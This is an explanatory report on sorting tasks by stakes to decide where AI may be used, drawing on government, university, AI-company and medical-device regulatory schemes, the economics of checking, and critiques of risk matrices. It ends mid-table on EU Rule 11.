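# Sorting tasks by stakes to decide where AI may be used

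## What it means to permit AI by stakes

Many organisations decide where people may use artificial intelligence (AI) by asking how much damage a mistake would do. This report calls the practice tiering. Someone estimates the stakes of each task: how bad the consequences of a mistake would be, how many people they would reach, and whether anyone could undo them. Tasks with similar stakes go into the same tier, and every task in a tier gets the same permission and the same checks. AI use is unrestricted or nearly so in the lowest tier, conditional higher up, and sometimes forbidden at the top. Medical regulators sort software into risk classes on much the same principle, and governments, universities and AI companies now apply it to general-purpose AI.

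Oregon's state government adopted a fairly typical scheme in June 2026. Under the State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposed use counts as lower-risk only if the data belong to the two least sensitive of the state's four levels, the audience is internal, and a suitable person reviews the output. Grammar correction, summaries, translation, spam filtering and some coding tools fall into this category. The agency proposing the use sends the state's central IT office a form describing the risks it sees and how it will test and monitor the tool.

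Oregon puts a use of AI in its higher-risk tier if it has a public audience, draws on confidential (level 3) data, affects someone's rights (by judging their eligibility for a service, say, or their work), informs a safety decision, or relies on techniques such as facial recognition. Examples include public chatbots and data processing that informs water treatment ratios or load-bearing specifications for bridges. The state's chief information officer must approve each higher-risk use. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) add a detailed list of risks, a testing plan, a monitoring plan and a plain-language public disclosure. Officials are still working out much of the detail, so for now the main requirement is the chief information officer's approval. Oregon forbids any use of AI on level 4 data and does not let AI make decisions without appropriate human review.

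The lower tier still requires a light check. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) asks the reviewer to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong. For repetitive jobs, such as turning scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me."

### The five steps

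Schemes like Oregon's differ in wording and strictness, but they all go through the same five steps.

Designers of such a scheme first choose what to classify. Oregon's framework classifies a use case, meaning a tool together with a purpose. For Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which state employees may already use, the State of Oregon's *Copilot General Usage Procedure* (2026) instead classifies eight tasks, each for three sizes of audience. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* classifies whole AI systems. If a product gets a single tier, that tier applies to everything people later do with it, whereas a scheme that classifies single actions needs a person or software to classify each one as it comes up.

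The choice of unit also determines what the scheme leaves out, and these exclusions are not always based on stakes. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) covers generative AI, which produces new text or images, and agentic AI, which pursues goals with little human help. It excludes systems that use only statistics or conventional machine learning. The tiers would therefore cover a chatbot that drafts a letter about a benefit decision, but not an older statistical model that helps decide who receives the benefit.

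The next step is to score each task. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes classifying each government use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of an error. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more explicit method in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, using a language model to rate 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The ratings took into account whether the task's effects were reversible, whether its output stayed private or went to a team or the public, and how much disruption or financial, legal or safety harm an error could cause. The model then assigned each conversation to one of four tiers, from "ephemeral" (private, fully reversible, no lasting consequences) to "high stakes" (irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact).

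Someone then has to turn the scores into tiers. At Stanford, the person deploying the system picks the tier. Under the State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026), the agency applies the framework first and the central IT office reviews the result. The University of Iowa spares its staff some of this work by publishing ratings for common tasks: summarising a document is low risk, writing code is medium, and summarising a meeting is high because of complications with recording. Oregon's Copilot table instead puts documents and meetings in the same row and rates summaries of either for personal use as routine, the lowest tier on its scale.

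Each tier then gets a permission and a set of checks. Stanford lets people deploy low- and moderate-risk systems as soon as they complete a checklist, if the university built the system or has approved the supplier. High-risk systems and unapproved third-party tools go to the privacy and security offices for a data risk assessment. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* adds human oversight, annual review and a tested kill switch for the high tier. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) is more specific about the human role, matching the level of risk to a person who commands the system's overall use, one who takes part in its decisions, or one who supervises from outside. In Oregon's Copilot table, permission tightens as the audience grows. A summary for oneself is "Routine Use", one for use within an agency needs documented review, and one for the public is "Discouraged".

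The last step is revision. Stanford requires a new classification when a system gains new data, tools or audiences, when its owners replace the underlying model, or when an incident or near miss reveals an unnoticed risk. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, has each team keep a register of what it has delegated, at which tier, why, and with what results. Moving a task back to a human should then be routine and cause no embarrassment.

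### The same idea in AI companies' terms of use

AI companies impose a version of tiering on their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the policies still referred to high-stakes "decisions". The newer wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person.

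Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas, including medical advice, hiring, credit and public benefits, in which a qualified person must review an AI recommendation and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. If machinery could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and limits on speed, force or dose must work independently of the model. Internal drafting, research and summarising are exempt from these requirements unless they are themselves the final recommendation.

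Some decisions don't require human review because they favour the person concerned. Where the law allows, an insurer may pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without review, but may not refuse one that way. The rules exist to protect individuals, so they treat a wrong refusal, but not a wrong payment, as a high-stakes error, even if the insurer would see it differently. Scoring stakes always involves choosing whose loss matters.

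Anthropic has also changed when its high-risk requirements apply. *Usage Policy Update*, an earlier revision, limited them to output that reaches consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, so they now cover an employer ranking job applicants. Both companies monitor for violations, but the customer is the first to judge whether a use is high-risk.

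### Why put the checks where errors hurt most

The argument for sorting tasks by stakes is economic. Checking AI output takes experts' time, and there are too few experts to check everything properly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing work to AI agents, describes human expertise as a potential bottleneck, because following long chains of machine reasoning and switching between tasks make reviewers worse at spotting errors. Stanford's designers let most systems through on a checklist for a similar reason, because central review of everything would halt deployment. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) separates "high-impact" uses from all others so that managers can accept more risk where less is at stake.

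A small calculation makes the argument exact. Suppose that AI gets a task wrong with probability *p*, that an error costs *L*, and that a check of depth *s*, from 0 to 1, catches that share of the errors. On average the check saves *s* × *p* × *L*. It costs *C*(*s*). *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this cost as a curve that climbs ever more steeply, since a quick look finds the obvious slips while a deep check means redoing the work or calling in an expert. Checking should continue until the next bit of depth costs as much as it saves:

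*C*′(*s*) = *pL*

Here *C*′ is the added cost per unit of extra depth. If *L* rises and nothing else changes, the check should go deeper, unless it already catches everything. If *pL* is smaller than *C*′(0), the value of *C*′ at zero depth, no check is worth its cost. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues let short tasks of low importance and high certainty bypass their full procedure for delegating work.

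People already behave a little as the formula recommends. Shao and colleagues found that conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest, while the share of users who took the output unmodified fell from 21% to 13%. A formal scheme makes this habit a rule, so it also applies to people who don't already have it.

How much checking an organisation saves by permitting AI by stakes depends on how much of its work falls in each tier. Among the conversations that Shao and colleagues could assess, 20% fell in the lowest tier, 24% in the next, 44% in the "consequential" tier and 12% in the high-stakes tier. An organisation with that mix would have to check 56% of its AI work closely if it checked both of the top two tiers, but only 12% if it checked just the high-stakes tier. These figures are rough, because they describe consumer chats rather than any one employer's workload,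 and because the researchers refined each rating on just ten hand-labelled conversations before a larger trial run.

### Sorting by something other than stakes

Stakes correspond to *L*, but the best amount of checking also depends on *p* and *C*. Some schemes sort tasks by *p* or *C* instead, or by a different harm, and real policies often mix these methods implicitly.

Sorting by data sensitivity guards against leaks, which can happen even when the AI does its task perfectly. The University of Iowa allows only public data in AI tools it has no contract for, whatever the task. The State of Oregon (2026) has employees classify Copilot's output by its content, starting from the sensitivity of the input. Stanford developed its tiers from its older data classification and now also considers an AI system's power to act, influence decisions and run without supervision.

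Sorting by model capability means sorting by what a model can do, whoever uses it. OpenAI's policy, for instance, calls for safeguards before deployment in proportion to the risks a capable model poses. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* treats capability separately from its tiers of use, and says that certain capabilities should automatically trigger stricter access or outside review. Capability affects *p*, since a better model may make fewer mistakes, but it also affects deliberate misuse, which the formula does not include.

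Sorting by ease of verification concerns *C*. Tomašev and colleagues list ease of verification separately from criticality (their word for the severity of a failure) and reversibility. Software can check a mathematical proof no matter how much depends on the proof, while open-ended research needs expensive human oversight or a researcher who is already trusted.

Suppose an engineer at a state transport department asks an AI model to work out the load limit of a public bridge from published drawings. The four methods give different answers.

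| Sorting by | Question | Answer for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | What happens if the output is wrong? | Top tier: the bridge could fail under traffic |
| Data sensitivity | What happens if the input leaks? | Bottom tier: the drawings are already public |
| Model capability | What could this model do in anyone's hands? | The same as for any other task with this model |
| Ease of verification | How cheaply can someone check the output? | Fairly light controls: a second engineer can redo the calculation |

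Oregon would send this request to its chief information officer, since it informs a safety decision. A purely data-based rule would wave it through.

Permission to use AI can be graded without considering harm. *Classifying and Indicating Permitted AI Use in Coursework*, by Taura at the University of Tokyo, sets out labels from T0 (no AI) to T5 (nearly any use) that teachers attach to each assignment according to what students should learn from it. A teacher can label an exercise T0 even if its answer matters to nobody outside the classroom, because the student needs the practice.

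### What the strategy has to assume

The economic case holds only if five things are true.

1. *People can judge stakes in advance.* Someone has to estimate *L* when assigning the task, before seeing the output and often before knowing who will use it.

2. *Tier lines hold under pressure.* Anyone in a hurry gains by placing work in a lower tier. Under self-classification, where the developer or user picks the tier with no outside check beforehand, that same person does the placing. Stanford tries to counter this by making inaccurate self-certification a disciplinary matter. *HAIF* warns that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward".

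3. *Errors in low tiers stay there.* A light check on an internal summary makes sense if a wrong summary costs little. That depends on its downstream use, meaning whatever people or other software later do with it. Anthropic's exemption for internal research and summaries relies on the qualified reviewer at the end to catch anything that went wrong earlier.

4. *Review in high tiers works.* In the formula, *s* is the share of errors that the check catches. A reviewer who signs without finding anything leaves *s* at zero, and the organisation has paid for the review and allowed the dangerous use as well.

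5. *A task does not change its stakes while it runs.* This is easy to grant for a single translation. An AI agent, which works through a task in several steps using software tools, may begin by reading a mailbox and end by deleting messages or sending new ones. Stanford reclassifies an agent when its data, tools or audience change; until then, the tier it received at deployment covers every step it takes.

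## How stakes are scored and cut into tiers

Most schemes score a task on the same five inputs. Severity (how badly an error hurts each person or organisation affected), the number affected, and reversibility together make up *L*, the harm an error would cause. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. Autonomy, or how far the AI acts without a person approving its steps, mostly affects the score by making harm more likely, since nobody is there to catch an error before it takes effect.

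Officials usually have verbal descriptions of these inputs rather than numbers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which writes the federal government's rules on AI, gives officials a *Risk consequence guidance table* with five levels, from insignificant to severe. Each level combines severity, reach and reversibility. For access to public services, "minor" covers limited, reversible problems for some people, and "severe" covers widespread, irreversible ones for most users.

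This works when the three rise together, but a grave and permanent harm to one person is hard to place. In the row for general harm, "minor" means isolated incidents with mild effects, and "severe" means profound harm to broad segments of the public. A man who loses his home after a wrong decision fits neither description. An earlier version of the table, the agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, had a separate row for decisions influenced by AI, which the current table lacks. The top level of that row included endangering lives.

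### Multiplying, or reading off a grid

One way to combine the inputs is to multiply likelihood by cost, which gives the expected loss. A 4% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $4,000, the average over many such cases.

Few organisations have real figures for the likelihood and impact of harm from a new use of AI, so some multiply ratings instead. A tool described by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score. A product of 15 or more is high risk, 10 to 14 is medium, and anything below 10 is low. The scores are only ranks, so their product is not an expected loss. If both scales run from 1 to 5, the worst impact counts five times as much as the mildest, even if it is a thousand times as bad. A catastrophe with the lowest likelihood then scores 5 and is rated low risk.

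The other way is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, consequence on the other and a rating in each cell. The designer fills in the cells by judgement and can rate a rare catastrophe higher than multiplication would. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says these grids are popular because they are simple, use traffic-light colours and are useful when data are scarce. Regulators of medical software also use grids, but with different axes.

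A scheme can also prevent a low score on one input from offsetting a high score on another. The Queensland Government's *FAIRA LITE framework*, a short assessment for officials' limited uses of AI, rules out irreversible changes to government data structures and anything that affects safety-critical systems, even when the likelihood of harm is low.

The best-documented grid for government AI is Australian. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* crosses five levels of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, with five levels of consequence, which gives 25 cells. Grouped by rating, they come out like this:

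| Consequence | Rated low if the harm is | Rated medium if it is | Rated high if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | rare, unlikely or possible | likely or almost certain | – |
| Minor | rare or unlikely | possible, likely or almost certain | – |
| Moderate | rare | unlikely, possible or likely | almost certain |
| Major | – | rare or unlikely | possible, likely or almost certain |
| Severe | – | rare | unlikely, possible, likely or almost certain |

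Eleven of the 25 cells are rated "medium", including at least one at every level of consequence. A severe harm that will almost never happen gets the same rating as an insignificant harm that is almost certain to happen.

The policy that contained this grid took effect in September 2024, when InnovationAus described the same boundaries for high-risk use in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) replaced it on 15 December 2025, and agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start the assessments the new version requires. Under the agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officials still rate likelihood and consequence in words and read the result off a matrix, which is now part of the assessment tool.

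They do this for eight kinds of harm, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public confidence, and the highest rating becomes the overall rating. A low rating for privacy therefore can't offset a high one for discrimination. The ratings also don't add up, so a use rated medium for all eight harms ends in the same tier as a use rated medium for one and lower for the rest.

If every rating is low, a second official can approve the use and end the assessment. A single medium rating means a full assessment, unless the agency narrows the use or drops it. For a high rating, the agency's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires a board or senior executive to govern the use and review it at least once a year. For a medium rating, agencies only have to consider such oversight. A rare but severe harm is rated medium on the 2024 grid, so it would require a full assessment but not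 oversight by a board or senior executive.

With the current tool, officials also rate the risk before adding any new controls, whereas in a 2024 trial they rated it with planned controls included. The older method was circular because a planned human check could lower the rating to "low", which excused the use from the full assessment that might have shown whether the check would work.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

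Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed such grids mathematically and found that they often rank risks in the wrong order. The Australian grid can illustrate the problem. The trial's likelihood bands put "rare" below 5% and "almost certain" at 91% or above. The dollar amounts below are invented. They start at $1,000 for an insignificant harm and rise tenfold with each consequence level, reaching $10 million for a severe one.

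| Harm | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% (rare) | $10 million (severe) | $400,000 | Medium |
| B | 95% (almost certain) | $100,000 (moderate) | $95,000 | High |
| C | 4% (rare) | $100,000 (moderate) | $4,000 | Low |
| D | 95% (almost certain) | $1,000 (insignificant) | $950 | Medium |

Harms A and D get the same rating, although A's expected loss is about 420 times as large as D's. Cox calls this loss of resolution "range compression". Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

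The grid also puts two of the six possible pairs in the wrong order, placing B above A and D above C. It ties one pair and orders the other three correctly, the same number that coin tosses would get right on average.

It passes one of Cox's basic tests, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. With these amounts, the smallest possible "high" risk is about $91,000 and the largest possible "low" risk is under $5,000. But "medium" risks range from under $1,000 to almost $500,000, so that category overlaps both of its neighbours.

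A review of risk matrices from the oil industry, summarised in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, found inconsistent colouring in most of the papers it examined. Some red cells, meaning "unacceptable", represented smaller risks than some yellow ones.

Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two grid splits each at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are under 0.5, medium if one is over, and high if both are. Suppose also that the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk an organisation faces. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated low. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.065 and is rated medium. Every medium risk in this organisation is smaller than every low one, so anyone who used the grid to pick the larger of the two would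 be wrong every time.

This happens when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse harms tend to be rarer. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog that works through Cox's proofs, calls the grid's information "worse than useless" in that case. The condition is fairly common because organisations tend to fix or abandon anything that often goes badly wrong, which leaves them with frequent small failures and rare large ones. An AI tool still in use after a few months probably has this kind of risk profile.

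Cox also objects that the categories don't show where money would do most good, which depends on how much risk a measure removes and what it costs. Cox's other objection is that the inputs are subjective, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. This second problem came up in the Australian trial, in which 21 agencies tested a draft of the tool in late 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that 43% of survey responses listed the risk rating among the hard parts, and that officials with little background in risk or data struggled most. Most of them had tried only simple, low-risk uses.

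New South Wales has responded to the same problem by making its process more rigid. The state replaced long self-assessments with a procedure that sets the level of oversight automatically and can take under half an hour, iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Fixed questions should make two officials more likely to agree, but they don't restore the detail lost in a three-level rating. If the rule behind the questions is wrong, every agency will now make the same mistake.

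### What the defenders of matrices reply

Practitioners have mostly defended risk matrices as aids to discussion. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values them because they produce quick results in a workshop and show complicated data at a glance, but he accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings with them. Talbot (2023) argues in *What's wrong with risk matrices?* that many critics blame the tool when the method is at fault, and that blind trust in quantitative analysis is just as bad.

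There is also some evidence that the worst case is uncommon. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's warning on real data about infections from tainted blood, where the more severe harms were less frequent. They confirmed that the problem exists but found it limited in practice, and they recommended that matrices inform decisions but not determine them.

That recommendation is hard to apply to tiering, where the decision depends on the rating. An official filling in a form has less room than someone in a workshop to object that harm A is obviously worse than harm B, because the cell determines whether the use is permitted and which checks apply. The Australian guidance leaves some room for judgment, since officials must explain each rating and choose the higher one when in doubt.

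A more ambitious reply is to keep the grid and improve its inputs. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), a paper on public hazard warnings, derives warning levels from probability forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be. Forecasters can then compare their warnings with what happened. An organisation could similarly record its predicted error rates and check them after a few months, but it would need to count its errors, and those in the lower tiers may never be discovered.

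### How volume changes the total

Even a perfect score for a single use leaves out how often people use the tool. The harm to expect over a year is:

expected loss = number of uses × error rate × harm per error

The figures below are invented, for two tools in the same government agency.

| | Summarising incoming letters (low tier) | Recommending decisions on disability pensions (high tier) |
|---|---|---|
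| Uses per year | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Harm per error | $5 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per use | $0.10 | $500 |
| Expected loss per year | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Each pension recommendation is 5,000 times as risky as a summary, yet the summaries do twice as much harm in total.

The score per task still puts the tiers in the right order for assigning reviewers. Comparing every letter with its summary, at $1 a letter, would cost $2 million and save at most $200,000. Expert review of every pension recommendation, at $100 each, would cost $20,000 and could save up to $100,000. When an organisation pays for each check, the number of uses multiplies cost and benefit equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

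Volume matters for one-off costs such as testing. If $30,000 of testing halved the error rate of the summaries, it would save $100,000 in the first year. The same improvement to the pension tool would save $50,000, or only $10,000 if reviewers were already catching 80% of its errors. An organisation that reserves thorough testing for the top tier may therefore spend the money where it saves less.

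The number of uses also distorts the likelihood ratings. The Australian trial defined likelihood as the chance that a harm happens "within the foreseeable future", without specifying a number of uses. If each use causes the harm with probability *e*, the chance of at least one case in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. A harm that follows from one use in 10,000 has a 1% chance of happening in 100 uses, which is "rare", and about a 95% chance in 30,000 uses, which is "almost certain". That is the highest rating, so three million uses would be rated the same, although they would produce about 300 cases.

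Multiplying the average error rate by the average harm per error can also mislead, because it treats the two as unrelated. Suppose that 90% of letters are routine, with an error rate of 1% and a harm of $1 per error. The other 10% are complicated, with an error rate of 11% and a harm of $1,000 per error. The average error rate is 2% and the average harm is about $101, so multiplying them gives roughly $2 a letter. The true figure is about $11, because the tool makes errors most often on the letters where an error does the most harm. An organisation that knows only its averages can put such a task in too low a tier, even if both averages are accurate.

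### Christiano's definition of low stakes

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of low stakes that applies to a stream of decisions. Under his definition, a situation is low-stakes if any small group of the AI's decisions matters little, and only its average behaviour matters over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

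The formal version has three quantities. The largest difference that any one decision can make is *ρ*. The delay *k* is the number of decisions that the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the latest results. *T* is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an AI that does what people want, within a fixed multiple of

*ρk*√*T*

Because of the square root, the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions. With four times as many decisions, the bound on the average shortfall halves. But the bound is useful only if *ρk*, the most damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake.

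Christiano wanted to isolate one part of a research problem and didn't expect real deployments to meet the condition. The condition is still a useful test for a bottom tier because it takes into account two things that a score per task usually leaves out. One is the delay before correction. If the letter tool broke completely and staff noticed within a week, the agency would lose at most about $190,000 at $5 a summary. If they took a year, it could lose $10 million, even though the score for a single summary would be the same.

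The other is the worst single decision, because *ρ* is a maximum and can be large even when the average is low. Letters that average $5 may include one in a million that reports a gas leak. Similarly, an AI agent that tidies a shared drive does mostly trivial work but could delete the only copy of a file.

Several ordinary "low-risk" tasks fail the test because nobody finds out about the errors. Oregon counts spam filtering as lower-risk, but if the filter deletes messages outright, the recipient never learns that a real one is missing, and the delay *k* has no limit. Translation errors can also go unnoticed when the reader doesn't know the original language. A meeting summary becomes impossible to correct once someone has deleted the recording and the participants have forgotten what they agreed.

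A small change can often make such a task pass. For example, a spam filter that moves messages to a folder for 30 days gives people a chance to find mistakes. For high-volume work, checking a sample shortens the delay. If 2% of summaries are wrong, a reviewer who reads 150 at random and recognises any error they see has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. By the same test, a task with a higher score can be safer than it looks. An insurer that overpays some claims but audits them monthly and can recover the money has a short delay and a limited worst case.

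All of this depends on people being able to recognise errors. Christiano warned that even if every decision were low-stakes, people who didn't understand what the AI was doing could let things go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that they had no reason to reverse.

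## How regulators sort medical software by risk

Regulators of medical software sort it by how ill the patient is and how directly the software's output leads to treatment. They judge both largely from the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for, known in law as its intended purpose. They mostly leave out the likelihood of harm, which government AI policies usually combine with its severity.

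### The IMDRF grid

The best-known grid comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a machine, such as a phone app that checks moles for cancer. It does not cover software that drives a pump or a scanner.

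One axis is the state of the patient's condition:

- *Critical*: accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.
- *Serious*: accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment matters for limiting irreversible harm, but the case is not normally urgent.
- *Non-serious*: the disease progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

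The other axis is the role of the information:

- *Treat or diagnose*: a person or another device will act on the output at once or soon.
- *Drive clinical management*: the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by aiding a diagnosis or picking out early signs of disease.
- *Inform clinical management*: the output adds to what people know, for example by listing treatment options, but triggers no action in the near term.

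Together they give four categories, with IV the highest:

| Role of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | I | I | II |
| Drive | I | II | III |
| Treat or diagnose | II | III | IV |

If each axis is scored from 1 (lowest) to 3, the category is the sum of the two scores minus 2, with a minimum of I. Lowering the seriousness of the condition by one level therefore has the same effect on the category as making the software's role one level less direct.

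IMDRF puts software that reads the brain scans of patients with acute stroke in Category IV, because the condition is critical and the output is a diagnosis. Doctors need to know quickly whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke, since clot-dissolving drugs help patients with a clot but can kill those with a bleed. Software that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in Category II, because IMDRF counts that condition as serious but not usually urgent, and the software only aids the diagnosis.

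Software with the same function can fall into different categories depending on the disease and the patients. A risk score for colorectal cancer in high-risk people is in Category III, one for stroke or heart disease in Category II, and one for migraine in healthy people in Category I. The category also depends on what the manufacturer claims the software does. A program that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV, but one that supplies pictures and growth data to help a clinician decide is in Category III.

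If a manufacturer names several conditions, the most serious one determines the software's category. The software should be reassessed if its intended purpose changes. It keeps its own category even as a module in a larger system, so a Category I program can provide input to a Category IV program and remain in Category I.

Some of the results are odd. Sound therapy for tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, is in Category III because it treats a condition that IMDRF counts as serious. A calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take before a meal is in Category II because it only aids treatment, although a wrong dose of insulin can kill. Another IMDRF rule might correct this, because it counts a serious situation as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialists. That would raise the calculator to Category III, the same category as the tinnitus therapy.

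### Context, users and indirect harm

IMDRF meant the categories as a shared vocabulary and gave them no legal force. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, supplements them with a long list of features that can change a product's risk, including who uses the product and where, how early in a patient's care its output arrives, how much it does without human involvement, whether users can follow its reasoning, and how it changes after release. N81 also covers software inside machines.

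There is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, so in N81 IMDRF suggests assuming that it will (a probability of 1) and estimating the chance of harm from other factors where possible. Under N81, as in Australia's current tool for government AI, assessors should rate the risk before counting any safeguards.

Nearly identical software can carry different risks depending on who uses it. Software that relieves pain is riskier for arthritis patients who cannot take other pain medication than for cancer patients who use it alongside their drugs. The arthritis patients have nothing to fall back on if the software fails, even though cancer is the graver disease. Another program highlights trends in data from a wearable monitor for people with heart failure. If only the patient sees the trends, the patient has to notice when to call a doctor. Sharing the trends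 with a clinician lowers the risk that a warning sign is missed, but the software must then present the data clearly to both patients and clinicians.

When medical software harms people, it usually does so indirectly, through late, missing or wrong information. IMDRF therefore counts a loss of effectiveness as harm, even if it injures nobody directly. One of its examples is software that searches health records for early signs of diabetes. Doctors review only the patients whose scores pass a threshold, so patients the software misses may go without care years later. IMDRF still considers the overall risk fairly modest, because the condition is at an early stage and routine care offers other chances to notice it.

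N81 describes a product more fully than the 2014 grid does, but it gives no rule for turning that description into a risk category. IMDRF doubts that completely rigid categories are possible or useful everywhere, and leaves each country to decide how to weigh the factors. Two assessors could answer all of N81's questions identically and still choose different categories, which is less likely with the grid.

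### United States: three classes and a way out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The agency sorts devices into three classes by type instead of using the IMDRF grid.

Class I devices carry low risk. Their makers must register with FDA and report deaths and serious injuries, but most can start selling without a review. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, such as particular tests or labels. For most of them, the maker files a 510(k) notification to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Class III covers the riskiest devices, including many that sustain life. Their makers must apply for premarket approval and show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. A device with no comparable predecessor starts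 in Class III unless its maker persuades FDA, through the De Novo procedure, that it belongs in a lower class.

Congress took some software out of this system altogether. In December 2016 it excluded certain clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that replaced a version of 6 January on 29 January. A software function must meet all four of these criteria:

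1. *Input.* It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. *Medical information.* It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. *Recommendation.* It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
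4. *Independent review.* It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

Under the input criterion, software that interprets patterns remains a device. Heart traces, genetic sequences and the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor all count as patterns, but a single blood pressure reading at a clinic visit generally does not.

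Under the recommendation criterion, software may offer a list of options, ranked or unranked, but may not issue a specific directive. When only one option makes clinical sense, a developer would have to add worse ones to stay exempt. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules in such cases if the function meets the other criteria. However, the function is still legally a device, and FDA could change this policy without a change in the law.

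When FDA judges whether a doctor can independently review software's advice, it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The bias is stronger when there is less time to consider other information.

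FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall in March, contains pairs of examples in which a small change brings a function back under FDA's oversight:

| Function that FDA leaves alone | Change that brings it back | Criterion it then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Independent review |
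| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself | Input |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Independent review |

The criteria depend little on how much harm an error would cause. Software that identifies a cancer patient as a candidate for a particular chemotherapy drug can be exempt if the doctor can review the basis for its recommendation, while software that measures a harmless nodule on a scan counts as a device. The exemption therefore depends mainly on how easily a doctor can verify the output. A doctor can check a recommendation against a patient's record and a guideline, but not a number that software has extracted from a raw signal.

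Stakes do matter in a few places. Urgency affects independent review, and software that meets the legal criteria for a Class III device cannot use the exemption. The health secretary can also bring a function back under the device rules, after public comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### European Union: Rule 11

The EU sorts medical devices, including software, into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that higher classes face stricter requirements and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale. For software, the important line is between Class I, where the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies, and Class IIa, where a notified body has to check.

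Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation sets the class for most medical software:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
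| Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
| The same, for vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

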